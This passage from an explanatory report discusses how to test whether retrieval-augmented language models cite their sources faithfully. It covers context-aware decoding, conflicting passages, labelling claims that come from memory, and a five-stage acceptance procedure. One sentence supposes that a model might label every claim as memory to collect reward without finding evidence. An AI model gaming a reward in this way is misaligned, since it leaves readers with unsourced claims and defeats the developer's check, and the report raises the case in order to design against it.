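On ordinary factual questions with genuine documents, the method raised the accuracy of the 30-billion-weight Llama model from 23.8% to 34.0%. On NQ-Swap, it raised the score from 9.6% to 37.7%. NQ-Swap replaces the correct answer in each document with a random name and counts the model as successful if it repeats that name. This is a sensible test of whether the model follows its context, but following the context is harmful when the document is wrong. Suppose someone had asked in 2021 how many World Cups Argentina had won, when "Two" was still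 the right answer, and the document had wrongly listed a third win in 2014. With the same probabilities, the method would have changed the model's answer from the correct "Two" to "Three".

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) criticises such methods for not adapting to how much attention the context deserves. It describes a variant that estimates the context's relevance by comparing the two sets of predictions at each step. This might help when a document is irrelevant, but not when it is relevant and wrong.

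Context-aware decoding does little when the passage and the model's memory agree. If the model would almost certainly write "Berlin" with or without the document, the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and the prediction barely changes. The method also does not choose the citation. Its benefit is probably smaller now than in 2023, since most of the models that Abbas and colleagues tested followed edited passages over 85% of the time without it.

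### Changing what the writer receives and the reader sees

A system can choose the evidence for each sentence and then give the writing model only that evidence. If the model receives only passage 4, it cannot take a claim from any other retrieved passage. Attribute-first generation also chooses the evidence before writing, but its writing model still receives the full documents and can take details from outside the chosen text.

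The model could still have supplied it from memory. The restriction can also hide disagreement. In the grapefruit example, a model that receives only passage 4 cannot warn the patient that three other passages advise against the juice. The system therefore has to check for conflicts before it selects the evidence.

To do that, it could record each retrieved passage's answer to the question, group the passages that agree, and merge copies of the same article. The patient could then read that two passages call the juice safe and three advise against it. The developer should test the contradiction checker on passages that differ only in a number or a "not". Some models already flag passages that contradict their memory, as Qwen2.5-14B did in about a quarter of Abbas and colleagues' cases. This does not show that they would report a conflict between two passages.

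The system could also answer each question twice, first without sources and then with them, and show the reader where the answers differ. If the assistant first says that the juice is safe but advises against it after reading the passages, the passages probably changed the answer. The developer should generate each answer a few times, because a model that selects words at random can change its answer even when the passages have no effect.

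When the two answers agree, as they often do for well-known facts, the comparison doesn't show where the second one came from. The models Abbas and colleagues tested could produce the number without passages in 33% to 84% of the claims that the substitution test traced to memory, but also in 10% to 60% of those it traced to the passages.

If a model answers once before searching and again with the retrieved passages, the claims in its first answer cannot have come from those passages. The system could show these claims without citations, under a heading such as "From the model's memory, not checked against sources", and put claims written with the passages in a separate part of the answer. This is safer than using a detector to identify which claims came from memory, because warnings based on the detectors tested so far would mostly be false alarms.

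A developer who wants these labels would also have to change the support reward, because a reward like *DEEPRUBRIC*'s gives zero to uncited factual claims. Exempting labelled claims would fix this, but the model could then label every claim as memory instead of finding evidence, so the reward would also have to favour sourced claims wherever the passages contain the answer.

### A procedure for accepting or rejecting a system

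An organisation choosing a system should set its limits before testing and use questions like those its users ask. It can run five tests, most of them on about 400 claims. Taking one claim from each answer keeps the results independent, since claims in the same answer share a context and often fail together.

| Stage | Test | Sample | What a good result allows the organisation to say |
|---|---|---|---|
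| Sources | Open every link and search for every quotation | All citations in 400 answers | The sources exist and the quotations are exact |
| Support | People compare each claim with its cited text | 400 claims, including uncited ones | Few claims lack support |
| Choice of citation | Plant words from the claim in an uncited passage | 400 claims | Matching words rarely attract a citation |
| Origin | Replace a fact throughout the passages | 400 claims with a clear result | Answers usually follow the documents when a fact changes |
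| Conflict | Supply passages that disagree | 100 questions | The system usually reports disagreement |

Software can run the first test on every citation. If the vendor guarantees exact quotations, one altered quotation shows that the guarantee has failed. A person has to open any links that block automated visitors.

Suppose the organisation will accept at most 5% unsupported claims. If 12 of 400 claims are unsupported, the measured rate is 3%, but the 95% interval runs from 1.7% to 5.2%, so the true rate could be above the limit. With 11, the interval ends just below 5%, so the organisation would accept the system with up to 11 unsupported claims in 400. Software can judge more claims, but people should first check a sample of its verdicts.

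The planting test needs a control because many products give different answers from one run to the next. The organisation should run each question again without the planted words and subtract how often the citation moves anyway. With about 280 to 430 claims per model on each Wikipedia dataset, Khan and Bhuyan could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many claims. A citation that moves shows that the model can choose sources by matching words, but not that it wrote the claim from memory.

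The substitution test should change a fact by a believable amount and edit every copy of it, including those in titles. Abbas and colleagues got between 417 and 498 clear results per model from 800 short factual questions. They got only 89 from 800 questions in ELI5, which call for explanations, because few answers contained a number they could change. At that rate, 400 clear results would take about 3,600 questions. The organisation should also ask each question without passages and report results separately for facts the model can and cannot recall. A system tested only on private documents may appear to rely on its sources because it has no memory of the facts.

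Even a very good result on this test does not show that 95% of a system's ordinary citations are faithful, because in ordinary use the documents and the model's memory usually agree.

If a system reports 90 of the 100 disagreements planted in the conflict test, its true rate for conflicts of that kind is roughly 83% to 94%. The test set should include cases where several passages copy one source, so the organisation can check whether the system counts them as independent.

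The decision depends on how people will use the system. If readers will check every citation themselves, good results on sources and support may be enough. A hospital that replaces its leaflets when the advice changes should reject a system that fails the substitution test, because the answers might still give the old advice. It should also reject one that doesn't show when leaflets disagree, even if every citation is correct. If the vendor doesn't let customers control the documents the model receives, the hospital can't run either test and has no basis for saying that the answers come from its leaflets.
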